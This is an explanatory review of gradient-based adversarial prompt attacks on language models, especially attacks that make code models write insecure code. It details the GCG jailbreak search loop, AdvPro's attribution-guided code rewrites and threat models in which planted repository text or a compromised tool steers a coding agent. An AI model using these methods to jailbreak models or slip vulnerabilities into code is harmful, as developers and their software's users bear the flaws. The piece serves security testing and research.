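# Gradient-based prompt attacks that make code models write insecure code

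## What is being searched for when a prompt is optimised to produce insecure code?

A code model is a language model that programmers use to write or complete code. Given the opening of a file or a request in plain English, it returns code that usually works. Some of that code also contains a vulnerability, which is a flaw that lets an outsider make the program do something its owner did not intend, such as running the outsider's commands or handing over other people's data. Whether the flaw appears depends partly on the model and partly on the prompt, which is all the text the model receives before it starts writing.

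A gradient-based prompt attack starts from a prompt that the model completes safely. The attacker rewrites or adds a small amount of text, using gradients to decide which changes to try. A gradient gives the direction and rate at which a score changes as the input numbers change. One family of methods rewrites parts of the surrounding program, and another writes a short comment. In both cases, the attacker wants the model to complete the same programming task with insecure code.

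### Two ways to finish the same line

A code model reads and writes tokens, units of text that often correspond to a piece of a word or identifier. *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* (Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2025) describes completion as a stream of likely next tokens. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one and appends it to the prompt, and the process repeats. No step checks whether the code is secure. The probabilities reflect which tokens tend to follow which in the model's training code, and public code contains both secure and insecure versions of many operations.

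The secure and insecure versions of a piece of code often both work, which is why both are plausible. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example from tests of coding agents, which are code models that can open files, run commands and edit a project. One task was to rebuild a Java service that imports archives whose entries are in YAML, a text format for structured data. Moonshot AI's Kimi-K3 read the entries with the library's default loader. Its code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four hidden security tests, because the default loader will build any class of object named in the uploaded text. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol used a restricted loader and passed all the tests. The specification required only that each entry become a mapping, and both loaders meet that requirement.

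Li, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Attribution-guided Adversarial Code Prompt Generation for Code Completion Models*, give two smaller examples from real Python projects. In one, two models wrote insecure code without any attack, so an attacker would not have needed to change the prompt. The prompt contains a function that configures a network connection, setting one option per line. It stops in the middle of the line that controls certificate verification, the check that a server is the one it claims to be. The value 1 turns the check on and 0 skips it. GitHub Copilot, a commercial coding assistant, and CodeGen-16B-mono, an open model with 16 billion parameters, both wrote 0, which lets an attacker on the network intercept data sent over HTTPS.

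In the other example, the completion changes. The function reads settings from environment variables and has to convert text into a Python value. `literal_eval()` accepts only literal values such as numbers and lists, whereas `eval()` executes whatever expression the text contains, so anyone who controls the text can run code. On the original prompt, both models wrote `literal_eval()`. Li and colleagues then added two assignments near the top of the file that gave the two functions aliases. This did not change the program's behaviour, but both models now wrote `eval()`. The appearance of the bare name `eval` in the opening lines may explain the change, but one example is not enough to establish that.

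A small change in the model's probabilities can switch its completion from safe to insecure. Suppose, for illustration, that at the blank the model gives the first token of `literal_eval` a probability of 0.55 and `eval` 0.40. Li and colleagues ran their open models with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, so the completion would be safe every time. If two extra lines shift each probability by 0.20, to 0.35 and 0.60, the completion would be insecure every time.

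These examples involve models that are now old, but current agents still respond to the text around the task. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents identical tasks in repositories that differed only in the security of related code. On 20 pairs of tasks in real C and C++ projects, the share of secure implementations was on average 35.4 percentage points lower where the similar code was insecure. The agents included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The effect was much smaller in a second set of 96 tasks, which called for new web applications. There, insecure neighbouring applications lowered the share of correct and secure results by 3.4% on average, compared with no neighbours.

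Added text can also make a model more likely to write secure code. When Wu and colleagues appended one sentence asking for secure code to every task, GPT-5.6-Sol's share of solutions that were both working and secure rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, although DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rose by barely a point. Neither experiment used optimised text, and the text in both had an obvious meaning, since one gave a flawed pattern to copy and the other an instruction to be careful. The experiments show that prompt text can affect whether current models write secure code, but not whether an alias or an odd-looking comment can do so.

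### The search, stated exactly

An attacker needs a score that registers progress before the completion flips. The usual one is the loss, which measures how improbable the model finds a chosen piece of text. Call the prompt $x$ and the target code $y$; the target code is the insecure line or snippet that the attacker wants the model to write, and $y_1, \dots, y_m$ are its tokens. The loss is

$$L(x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{m} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

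Each term measures how probable the next target token is, given the prompt and the target tokens before it. Suppose the target has three tokens, with probabilities 0.40, 0.90 and 0.90. Their product is 0.324 and the loss (with natural logarithms) is 1.13. If an edit raises the first probability to 0.60, the product becomes 0.486 and the loss falls to 0.72. An edit that raised it only to 0.45 would leave the greedy completion in the example unchanged, but the loss would fall slightly, so a search could keep that edit and try to improve on it.

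The attacker searches for a prompt $x'$, within some permitted distance of $x$, for which the loss on the target code is low enough that the model writes that code. The distance limit matters as much as the loss. Without it the problem is trivial, because the attacker could request insecure code outright or change the task until the insecure line became the right answer.

The search is normally restricted to semantics-preserving edits, which change the source code but not what the program does. Examples include renaming a variable throughout, adding an alias and inserting a comment, which the computer ignores. If the code before the blank does the same thing in both prompts, a secure completion of one is also a secure completion of the other, so a model that switches to an insecure completion has responded to something irrelevant to the task. Li and colleagues also require that a human developer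 be unlikely to notice the change, which is harder to check. Their own alias example may not meet this condition, since a reviewer might wonder why two functions have been given second names.

Studies usually sort target code by type of flaw, using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard catalogue of types of software weakness, maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. SQL injection, where text from a user becomes part of a database command, is CWE-89, and the unsafe YAML loader falls under CWE-502. In *SecureForge*, Einstein, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe the entries as weaknesses that could introduce vulnerabilities. A call to `eval()` is a weakness wherever it appears, and it becomes a vulnerability when an outsider can reach it.

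Computing a gradient requires access to the model's weights, called white-box access. Anyone can get this with an open model, but customers of a commercial service normally have black-box access, meaning they see only the model's outputs.

### Who writes the prompt, and who is harmed

The same optimised text can arise from three quite different positions, and papers do not always keep them apart.

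Li and colleagues act as testers who want to know how far a model's secure completions depend on details that shouldn't matter. They present the answer as help in choosing a safer assistant. Their program, AdvPro, uses gradients to pick which parts of the prompt to rewrite. The insecure code stays in the experiment, so nobody is harmed unless someone else later uses the prompts. The tester's task is also the easiest technically, because the tester chooses the model, the file and the exact point where the completion begins, and no developer has to overlook anything.

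A third-party attacker has much less control and information. They write text that later enters the context of somebody else's model, for example in a source file that a coding agent opens while exploring a repository. They don't control the developer's request, and may not know which model will read the text or what else will surround it. The developer makes an ordinary request and receives vulnerable code. The people who use the finished software are also victims, and are probably worse affected, since the flaw exposes their data and they had no part in the exchange. Sun and colleagues say that deliberately planted vulnerable code would exploit the same mechanism that they measured, but they did not study such attacks, so their figures cover only accidental flaws.

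In the remaining position, a compromised tool, such as an editor extension, sits between the developer and the model and alters the query on its way. This again harms the developer and the software's users. Rubel and colleagues, discussing earlier work in which attackers inserted text into the victim's prompt, call this kind of write access a relatively strong assumption. A malicious tool with so much access could presumably change the developer's code directly, but an insecure line from the model would probably resemble the model's ordinary mistakes and give a reviewer less reason to suspect the tool.

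The third party and the tool's author often have to attack a commercial model whose gradients they can't access. They would have to run the search on an open model and rely on transfer, which means the attack also works on a model it wasn't optimised for.

### Poisoned training data and trained prefixes

Training-data poisoning also makes code models write insecure code. In the attacks that Rubel and colleagues study, the attacker plants samples in the public code on which a model will train. The model then learns to associate a phrase already common in the victims' files, such as a licence notice, with an insecure suggestion. Their attacker runs no optimisation, and the poisoned samples change the model's weights, which a prompt attack leaves unchanged.

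SVEN, which Jingxuan He and Martin Vechev published in 2023, uses a trained soft prefix that can steer a model towards writing secure or insecure code. The prefix is a set of vectors that the model processes before the prompt. Einstein and colleagues class SVEN as white-box prefix tuning. The vectors need not match the embedding of any token (the vector of numbers that represents the token in the model), so nobody can type them into a comment, and using them requires control of the machine that runs the model.

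### How often models write insecure code without an attack

An attack should be credited only with insecure code that the model would not have written anyway. Li and colleagues measured how often models from 2022 and 2023 wrote insecure code without an attack by giving them 544 unmodified prompts, each cut off just before a line that had once been vulnerable in a real Python project. On average, 15.7% of the completions reproduced the vulnerable line exactly, and 17.4% reproduced the line from the later fix, so nearly half of the matches were vulnerable. The remaining two thirds of completions matched neither line, but some were surely insecure in other ways, so 15.7% is better read as a minimum. Within a model family, larger models reproduced both versions more often, but in roughly the same proportion.

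There is no single equivalent figure for current models. The figure nearest to everyday use comes from Einstein and colleagues, who examined 203 Python tasks from recorded sessions between developers and coding agents. In 22 of them (11%), the work introduced at least one new finding from a static analyser, which scans code for known insecure patterns without running it. Static analysers miss flaws and raise false alarms, so the true rate could be higher or lower. The same team reports a vulnerability rate of 23% over 250 harmless-sounding prompts, even when the prompts asked for secure code and named the weaknesses to avoid. But they built that set from prompts that already tended to elicit weaknesses, so the 23% rate applies to known trouble spots.

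Other tests give higher numbers, largely because of what they include. Wu and colleagues built 450 tasks around real vulnerabilities and favoured difficult ones. Six leading agents produced working code on 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but code that was both working and secure on only 16.4% to 25.1%. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (Al Mamun and Uddin, 2026) reports that 29.2% of the working samples from four open-weight models failed the security test on CWEval, an easier benchmark of short tasks. With the paper's system, which retrieves CWE entries and runs automatic tests, Claude Sonnet 5.5 produced code that was both working and secure on 92.1% of attempts. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) reports that about 44% of tasks yielded a known vulnerability, almost the same share as in its first edition. Veracode sells code-security products, so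 its figure deserves some caution.

Baselines range from 11% to well over half, so a headline rate from one study can't be used to judge an attack in another. Rates also vary by type of weakness within a single test. The models that Veracode tested wrote secure code in 83% of the SQL injection tasks and in 15% of those on cross-site scripting, where a web page runs a script that an outsider supplied. A fair baseline therefore has to come from the same model and the same prompts, with only the optimised text removed. Li and colleagues have such a baseline by design, because they attack only prompts that the model already completes with the line from the fix.

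## How can a gradient guide a search over discrete tokens?

A pixel's brightness is a number, so an attacker can alter an image by shifting every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, recomputing the gradient and repeating. Text doesn't allow such small steps. The gradient shows which small change to a token's embedding would lower the loss, but the changed vector almost never matches any real token's embedding. The attacker can only replace one token with another, which usually changes the embedding by a large amount.

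Trying every replacement would avoid the problem, but it would take a lot of computation. If a comment has 20 tokens and the model's vocabulary has 65,000, there are 1.3 million ways to change a single token. Measuring the loss for each one takes a forward pass (one run of the model over the text), and the search would have to start again after every change. A gradient can narrow the 1.3 million candidates to a few hundred or fewer.

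### The first-order estimate

Let $e$ be the embedding of the current token at some position, $e'$ the embedding of a possible replacement, and $g$ the gradient of the loss with respect to $e$. Each entry of $g$ is the slope of the loss along one coordinate. The change in loss is then

$$L(e') - L(e) = g \cdot (e' - e) + \tfrac{1}{2}(e'-e)^{\top} H (e'-e) + \dots$$

where $H$ records how the slopes themselves change. The first-order estimate keeps only $g \cdot (e' - e)$, as if the loss were a straight line. A negative value predicts that the replacement will lower the loss.

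One backward pass, which works back through the model from the loss to the inputs, gives $g$ for every position. Scoring each candidate then takes only one dot product. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) note in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* that scoring the whole vocabulary this way took less computation than one forward pass for all the models they considered.

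Many papers write the same estimate with one-hot vectors. A one-hot vector $x$ has one entry per vocabulary token, with a 1 for the token in use and 0 everywhere else. If the rows of a table $E$ hold the embeddings, then $e = E^{\top}x$, and by the chain rule the gradient with respect to $x$ is $Eg$. Its entry for token $b$ is $g \cdot e_b$. Replacing token $a$ with token $b$ moves the 1 from $a$'s entry to $b$'s, so the estimated change is $g \cdot e_b - g \cdot e_a$, which equals $g \cdot (e_b - e_a)$. At a given position, $g \cdot e_a$ is the same for every candidate, so a search can rank them by $g \cdot e_b$ alone.

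A toy example with two-dimensional embeddings shows how the estimate works and how it fails. Let $g = (-0.8, 0.3)$, $e = (1, 0)$, and the current loss be 1.13. The true losses in the last column are invented.

| Candidate | Embedding $e'$ | $e' - e$ | Estimated change | True loss after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | +1.1 | 1.60 |
| B | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | −0.8 | 1.25 |
| C | (1, −1) | (0, −1) | −0.3 | 0.90 |

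The estimate ranks B first, but swapping in B would raise the loss from 1.13 to 1.25. Token-gradient searches therefore run the model on each shortlisted candidate. With B and C on the shortlist, this takes two forward passes and shows that C is better.

The norm of the gradient, meaning its length, helps to decide which position to edit. Here it is $\sqrt{0.8^2 + 0.3^2}$, or about 0.85. If the gradient at another position had a norm of 0.1, a small change there could affect the loss much less. AdvPro's attribution scores use gradients in this way. The norm can't help choose between A, B and C, because it doesn't depend on the candidate. It does limit the estimated change in loss, which can never exceed the norm times the distance between the embeddings of the current token and the candidate. But a position can have a large norm and no token in a useful direction, which can only be found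 by computing $g \cdot (e' - e)$ for the candidates.

### HotFlip, AutoPrompt and GCG

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used the estimate to attack a classifier that read news articles character by character. The attack looked for the character change with the largest estimated increase in the loss on the correct label. To combine several changes, it used a beam search, which keeps a few of the best partial solutions at each stage. It scored each sequence of changes by adding up the estimates instead of measuring the loss of every alternative. The attack fooled the classifier on more than 90% of articles, even when only wrong answers given with 90% confidence counted.

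Ebrahimi and colleagues' second experiment is closer to editing code. They attacked a classifier that read film reviews word by word, and allowed only swaps that were likely to preserve the meaning. The two words had to have similar embeddings and be the same part of speech, and very common words could not be replaced. With one or two swaps under these rules, they could produce adversarial versions of only 2% of the correctly classified reviews. Requiring edits to preserve the semantics of code also shrinks the set of candidates, although names and comments can be changed more freely than the words in a sentence.

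Wallace and colleagues used the estimate to search for short phrases that mislead a model when placed before any input. They averaged the gradient over a batch of inputs, shortlisted the best tokens for each position and then measured the model's loss with phrases built from them. A three-word phrase cut one sentiment classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%.

*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) searched for prompts that would draw out what a model had already learned, rather than for attacks. It takes one position in the prompt, shortlists $k$ tokens by the gradient estimate, runs the model once with each and keeps the token that makes the right answer most probable. In the sentiment experiments, $k$ was 10 or 100. The resulting prompt, which a person would be unlikely to write, gave the language model RoBERTa an accuracy of 91.4%, compared with 85.2%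 for a handwritten one.

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) is a fairly small modification of AutoPrompt. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced it for jailbreaks, inputs that make a chat model comply with a request it was trained to refuse. The attacker appends a 20-token suffix to the request and changes only those tokens. The loss has the same form as the one for target code, with a different target text. Each step of the search runs as follows.

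1. Run the model forward and backward on the current prompt. For each of the 20 positions, this gives one gradient entry per vocabulary token.
2. At each position, keep the 256 tokens with the most negative entries. The 20 shortlists together contain 5,120 possible single-token swaps.
3. Make 512 copies of the prompt. In each copy, choose a position at random and replace its token with a random one from that position's shortlist.
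4. Run the model on all 512 copies and compute their exact losses.
5. Keep the copy with the lowest loss as the new prompt.

Zou and colleagues repeated this for 500 steps. The gradient only determines which tokens make a shortlist, and their rank within it doesn't matter. In the toy case with shortlists of two, B and C would be equally likely to be tested, and A would never be tested. The published algorithm doesn't compare the winning copy with the prompt it replaces, so the loss can rise from one step to the next.

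At each step, AutoPrompt tests token replacements at only one position, whereas GCG spreads its tests over all 20. When Zou and colleagues gave both methods 512 tests per step, GCG made the open chat model Vicuna-7B write an exact target string in 88% of cases, compared with 25% for AutoPrompt. AutoPrompt probably does worse because it often picks a position where no replacement helps much, which wastes the whole step.

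The search can also optimise one suffix for several prompts at once by summing the gradients and losses across them. It must then run every candidate suffix on every prompt, so the compute required grows in proportion to the number of prompts.

### How far the estimate can be wrong

The estimate is reliable only close to the current embedding. Suppose that on the straight line from $e$ to candidate B the loss changes by $-0.8t + 0.92t^2$, where $t$ is the fraction of the distance covered. The slope at the start is −0.8, which matches the gradient, and halfway along the loss has fallen by 0.17. At B, however, the loss is 0.12 higher than at the start. The search can't stop at the halfway point because no token has that embedding.

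*Faster-GCG* (2024) compares the gradient's ranking of replacements with the ranking by actual loss, over 640 samples taken during a search. The concordance correlation coefficient, which is 1 for identical rankings and close to 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.044. It rose to 0.285 when the method penalised replacements far from the current token, which fits the idea that long jumps cause much of the error. But distance can't explain all of it. In the toy case, B and C are equally far from $e$, so a distance penalty would still rank B first.

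The gradient can still be useful despite a coefficient of 0.044, because GCG needs only a shortlist that contains some good tokens. A more informative test in *ADAPT* (2026), a method for finding text that strongly activates a chosen feature inside a model, looked at where the replacements that actually lowered the loss fell in the gradient's ranking. These replacements were overrepresented in the top ranks but spread almost evenly across the middle ranks, so a shortlist misses many useful tokens. The gradient's estimate also favoured certain common tokens and consistently undervalued others.

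In *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs* (2024), Li, Guo and colleagues tried to improve the ranking by altering the backward pass. A language model is a stack of blocks that each add a correction to their input, so $z_{m+1} = z_m + R(z_m)$. The gradient travels back through each block by two routes, one directly through the addition and one through the correction $R$. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open chat model from Meta, the two contributions pointed in partly opposite directions in most blocks, and the direct one had a much greater effect on the loss. The team therefore halved the contribution from $R$ in every block. Over 100 requests, the share of prompts that produced the exact target text rose from 54% to 72%. When they shrank the direct contribution instead, the share fell to zero.

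Their other change replaced the gradient at a single token's representation in a middle layer. The replacement was the difference between that token's representation under the initial prompt and under the current one, scaled to the gradient's original length. This change alone gave 70%, and the two changes together gave 87%. The altered backward pass no longer produces the true gradient of the loss, but its result ranks whole-token swaps better, presumably because the true gradient describes the effect of tiny steps that the search never takes.

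The paper also reports that the combined method takes 4% of the time GCG takes at its default settings (3 minutes per prompt instead of 85). The time saving comes from testing 20 candidates per step instead of the default 512, since plain GCG also takes 3 minutes with 20 candidates. The better gradient makes up for the smaller number of tests. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, for example, cutting to 20 candidates lowered plain GCG's rate of exact matches from 95% to 73%, and the altered backward pass brought it back to 94%.

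### Blending tokens during the search

A search can also avoid long jumps by taking small steps and turning the result back into tokens afterwards. In *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024) give each position a weight for every token in the vocabulary. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. The model receives the weighted average of the token embeddings, and a real token is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. This is a continuous relaxation, which temporarily treats a choice between separate options as a quantity that can vary smoothly.

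An ordinary gradient step can leave the weights invalid, so a projection follows it. Suppose a step leaves B, C and A with weights of 0.7, 0.5 and −0.1. Subtracting 0.1 from each and setting negative results to zero gives the nearest valid set, 0.6, 0.4 and 0. The model would then read the embedding $0.6 \times (2, 0) + 0.4 \times (1, -1) = (1.6, -0.4)$, which belongs to none of the candidates.

A blend like this may have a very low loss even if no real token does. To discourage such blends, Geisler and colleagues add a second projection that limits how evenly the weights can be spread. It uses the Gini index, $1 - \sum_i p_i^2$, where $p_i$ are the weights. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 have an index of 0.48. With a limit of 0.32, the projection moves them to 0.8 and 0.2.

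After every step, the program takes the token with the largest weight at each position, runs the model on that text, and saves the best text so far. In the toy case it would choose B, and the loss would be higher than at the start. Rounding the weights can therefore bring back an error from jumping between tokens. Similarly, Geisler and colleagues found that many iterations could pass before the rounded text improved, even though their projections narrowed the choice at each position from about 65,000 tokens to about 10.

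Even so, the method competed well with GCG. On a version of Vicuna-7B, after one minute per prompt, it had succeeded on 87% of prompts and GCG on 83%. Geisler and colleagues report that it can reach the same result up to ten times faster, although their times are averages over 25 prompts processed in parallel. Its advantage looks smaller after a rough count of the computation each method does in that minute. At the reported speeds, projected gradient descent runs about 1,700 iterations, each with two forward passes and one backward pass, for a total of about 3,400 forward and 1,700 backward passes. GCG runs about 18 steps of 256 candidates, which takes about 4,600 forward passes.

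*REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) keeps this loop but computes the loss on several outputs sampled from the rounded prompt at each iteration, instead of on a fixed target text. This could be useful for code, since many different lines can contain the same weakness, but generating the outputs adds compute to each iteration.

### Search costs and recent changes to GCG

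Because the methods do different amounts of work in a step, model calls are a better measure of cost than steps.

| Method | Calls per step | Calls in a whole run |
|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | one forward and one backward pass for each partial solution kept | beam width × number of changes, for each kind of pass |
| AutoPrompt | one forward and one backward pass, then 10 or 100 forward passes | depends on the number of steps |
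| GCG, default settings | one forward and one backward pass, then 512 forward passes | about 256,000 over 500 steps |
| GCG with 20 candidates, with or without the altered backward pass | one forward and one backward pass, then 20 forward passes | about 10,000 if it also runs for 500 steps |
| Projected gradient descent | two forward passes and one backward pass | depends on the number of steps |

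The GCG total is consistent with the estimate by Geisler and colleagues that attacks searching over discrete tokens typically need more than 100,000 calls. Almost all of GCG's computation goes into testing candidates, with more than 500 forward passes for each backward pass by default, so computing the gradient faster would save little. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, avoid the backward pass by using a linear formula to predict the gradient from the model's internal state. They report a 532% increase in successful attacks per second, but for a one-step attack that changes embeddings directly and tests no candidates. With Qwen3-4B, that attack's success rate fell from 12.6% to 6.8%. The attacker also has to refit the formula for each new model and type of prompt.

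*The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces T-GCG, which draws the shortlist at random, favoring better gradient entries, and sometimes keeps a candidate that doesn't have the lowest loss. These changes are meant to help the search escape from prompts that no single swap can improve. A temperature controls how often the search keeps a worse candidate. If C and B, with losses of 0.90 and 1.25, were the only candidates, the search would keep B about 27% of the time at a temperature of 0.35. But the better of the two settings tested makes the temperature 0.005 times the loss. The search would then almost never keep B, because a worse candidate has a real chance only if its loss is very close to the lowest. That may be why the gains were small. On a model with one billion parameters, success rose from 68.7% to 73.6% when measured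 by the absence of refusal phrases, and did not clearly change when GPT-4o judged the answers.

GCG picks the position of each swap at random, and several papers replace that step. *Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2024) examines 1,000 steps of GCG and finds that the winning swaps usually replaced tokens whose gradient entry was positive. It proposes changing only those tokens. The one-hot formula suggests why this helps. The estimate subtracts the current token's entry, so a large positive entry lowers the estimated loss for every replacement at that position. Applied strictly, however, the rule can exclude useful swaps. In the toy case, the current token's entry is −0.8, so the method would skip the position even though C lowers the loss.

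The optimised tokens don't have to form a suffix. *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) varies their position in the prompt, for example by putting them at the front. *SlotGCG* (2026) inserts a probing token into every gap in the prompt, chooses where the optimised tokens should go, and then runs standard GCG there. Someone placing a comment in a source file has a similar choice, because most programming languages allow comments almost anywhere.

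*Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) tries to produce more natural text by changing where the candidates come from. A second model proposes replacements based on the words on both sides of a gap. The search then tests only a random selection of positions and candidates to limit calls to the attacked model.

With so many variants, a fair comparison needs a common budget. *Claudini* (2026) gives more than 30 existing methods the same computation and suffix length. An AI agent then studies the methods and their losses, writes new algorithms and tests them. The paper describes the resulting algorithms as state of the art.

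All these searches work on tokens, but a source file stores text, and converting between the two can undo an attack. If a search chooses the neighbouring tokens `lo` and `ad`, the file will contain `load`, which the model may read back as one token with a different embedding and a different loss. *Speedbumps* (2026), which uses a GCG-style search to attack a technique for speeding up text generation, discards any candidate whose text does not convert back to the same tokens.

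## How do attribution scores choose which parts of a program to rewrite?

An attribution score estimates how strongly one input token influences a chosen output. AdvPro, the testing program by Li and colleagues, computes these scores from gradients and edits the highest-scoring parts of a prompt. It uses the gradients only to choose where to edit, then applies a fixed list of rewriting rules and generates any new names randomly.

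### Prompts with two known endings

AdvPro requires both a secure and an insecure completion for each prompt, so each sample in its dataset contains the code before a vulnerable line, the vulnerable line, and the line that replaced it in the fix. In one sample, the prompt is part of a function that adds a text element to an XML document, and it stops at `elm =`. The vulnerable version calls `etree.SubElement(entry, name)`, which can allow crafted data to make the program unavailable. The fix calls a helper function, `xml_elem(name, entry)`, instead.

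Li and colleagues took their samples from the US National Vulnerability Database, keeping Python vulnerabilities whose entries linked to the code. This gave them 682 CVEs (publicly numbered vulnerabilities) and 1,496 pairs of files. Five students with an average of three years' security experience labelled the changes. Two reviewed each change independently, and a third settled disagreements. The team kept only one-line changes relevant to security, which left 544 samples from 284 CVEs in 36 CWE categories. The one-line rule makes the task feasible for small models, but it excludes flaws whose fix adds several lines, such as many missing permission checks.

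### Scoring each token

AdvPro runs the model on the prompt and takes two probabilities, $p_{vul}$ for the vulnerable completion and $p_{sec}$ for the secure one. It then computes the gradient of the gap between them with respect to each token's embedding $e_i$, and uses the norm of that gradient as the token's importance score:

$$B_i = \frac{\partial (p_{vul} - p_{sec})}{\partial e_i}, \qquad s_i = \lVert B_i \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_j B_{ij}^2}.$$

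The gap is more useful than $p_{vul}$ alone because greedy decoding picks the more probable completion. In the earlier toy case, `literal_eval` had a probability of 0.55 and `eval` 0.40, so the gap was −0.15. An edit that raised both by 0.02 would increase $p_{vul}$ but leave the gap and the greedy completion unchanged. To make `eval` the more likely of the two, an edit would have to raise the gap by more than 0.15.

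The formula treats each completion as a single token, although most lines of code contain several. Presumably the comparison is at the first token where the two lines differ. At any earlier token the two probabilities would be equal, so the gradient of their difference would be zero.

Suppose embeddings have two dimensions and a prompt contains three tokens, with gradients of (0.3, 0.4), (−0.6, 0.8) and (0, 0.1). The first token's score is $\sqrt{0.09 + 0.16} = 0.5$, the second's is $\sqrt{0.36 + 0.64} = 1.0$, and the third's is 0.1. AdvPro would prioritize the second token. A small step there can change the gap twice as much as an equally long step at the first token, and ten times as much as one at the third.

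That comparison assumes each step goes in the best direction, but the norm doesn't indicate which direction that is. A token with the opposite gradient, (0.6, −0.8), would also score 1.0, even though any small step that raises the gap under one gradient lowers it under the other. Suppose three possible new names for the second token would move its embedding by (0, 0.5), (0.4, 0.3) and (0.5, 0). The moves are equally long, but their estimated effects on the gap are +0.4, 0 and −0.3. The last one makes the secure completion more likely. AdvPro picks the new name at random, so it could choose any of them.

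With more dimensions, a random move is less likely to point in a useful direction. In a space of 2,500 dimensions, a step in a random direction typically has about 2% of the first-order effect of an equally long step in the best direction. This is only a rough guide because the embeddings of real tokens aren't randomly placed and most renames move the embedding a long way.

DAMP, an earlier attack on code models, used gradients to select the replacement names as well, which Li and colleagues cite as a difference from AdvPro. Discarding the gradient's direction is useful because many of AdvPro's edits don't swap one token for another. Turning a loop into a different kind of loop changes many tokens at once, and $g \cdot (e' - e)$ doesn't estimate the effect of such a change. A score that only ranks positions works with any kind of edit.

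### From token scores to the syntax tree

A single token is often too small a unit to edit. For example, the model's tokenizer splits the Python name `_add_text_elm` into six tokens, three of which are underscores. Li and colleagues therefore parse the prompt into a syntax tree, in which every name, expression and statement is a node. They score each node by adding up the scores of the tokens inside it.

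Adding up the scores favours larger nodes. If the three toy tokens formed one name, it would score 1.6 and rank above a one-token name with a score of 1.2, even though that single token is more influential than any of the three. A statement containing 20 tokens that score 0.1 each would total 2.0 and rank above both. Because a norm can't be negative, a one-line statement always scores at least as high as every name inside it. Taking the average would remove the advantage of size, but a single decisive token in a long statement would then add little to the statement's score.

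The algorithm as printed limits the bias. For each node, it looks up only the tokens on the line given by the node's line number, which in Python's syntax trees is the line where the node begins. A 20-line loop would therefore get scores only from its first line.

### The 14 edits and the search loop

Li and colleagues wrote 14 rewriting rules, grouped into five levels from single names to whole blocks of code.

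| Level | Rules | Harmless example |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Rename an identifier (1 rule) | `total` becomes `wqzt` throughout |
| Expression | Break a bracketed expression across lines; turn a conditional expression into an `if` statement; swap its two branches; turn a lambda into a named function; turn a comprehension into a loop (5 rules) | `"big" if n > 9 else "small"` becomes `"small" if not n > 9 else "big"` |
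| Simple statement | Store a call's result in a new variable; write out a shorthand assignment; replace an `assert` with an `if` statement that raises the same error (3 rules) | `count += 1` becomes `count = count + 1` |
| Compound statement | Swap the branches of an `if`; rewrite a `while`, a `for` or a `with` in another form (4 rules) | a `for` loop over a list of cities becomes a `while` loop that calls `next()` |
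| Block | Add an alias for an imported function (1 rule) | `root = sqrt` follows `from math import sqrt` |

These edits are meant to preserve the program's behaviour, but in Python some of them can change it. If `a` is a list, `a += [1]` changes the list itself, so any other variable that refers to it sees the change, whereas `a = a + [1]` creates a new list. Python skips `assert` statements when it runs in optimised mode, but it doesn't skip the `if` statement that replaces one. Renaming a function or method can break other files that call it. Some of the edited programs may therefore not be equivalent to the originals, but this probably had little effect on the results, because the experiments evaluate only the text of the completion.

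AdvPro scores the prompt, applies rules to high-scoring parts and asks the model to complete the result. It stops if the model writes the vulnerable line. Otherwise, it makes further changes to the edited prompt, for up to 20 rounds in total.

A successful prompt can therefore contain many edits, some of which may have had no effect. The published description includes no step for undoing an edit that moved the gap the wrong way. If a rename takes the gap from −0.15 to −0.20, later edits have to raise it by an extra 0.05.

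### Results against ALERT

Li and colleagues tested AdvPro on 13 open models from 2022 and 2023. When a model had first completed a prompt with the line from the fix, an attack counted as successful if it made the model write the exact vulnerable line instead. They compared AdvPro with ALERT, an older attack that only renames variables.

| Model | Parameters | Prompts attacked | AdvPro ASR | ALERT ASR |
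|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen | 0.35 billion | 86 | 41.9% | 23.3% |
| CodeGen | 2 billion | 105 | 40.0% | 29.5% |
| CodeGen | 6 billion | 122 | 38.5% | 31.1% |
| CodeGen | 16 billion | 135 | 52.2% | 29.9% |
| CodeGen2 | 1 billion | 85 | 44.7% | 21.2% |
| CodeGen2 | 3.7 billion | 96 | 32.3% | 19.8% |
| CodeGen2 | 7 billion | 103 | 30.1% | 23.3% |
| CodeGen2 | 16 billion | 102 | 26.5% | 15.7% |
| PolyCoder | 0.4 billion | 63 | 58.7% | 20.3% |
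| PolyCoder | 2.7 billion | 69 | 39.1% | 20.3% |
| SantaCoder | 1.1 billion | 95 | 36.8% | 18.9% |
| TinyStarCoderPy | 0.16 billion | 73 | 38.4% | 30.1% |
| StarCoder | 15.5 billion | 106 | 32.1% | 18.1% |
| **Average** | | | **39.3%** | **23.2%** |

AdvPro did better than ALERT on every model and took about a fifth of the time. The paper's average improvement of 69.6% is relative to ALERT's rate, and the absolute difference is about 16 percentage points.

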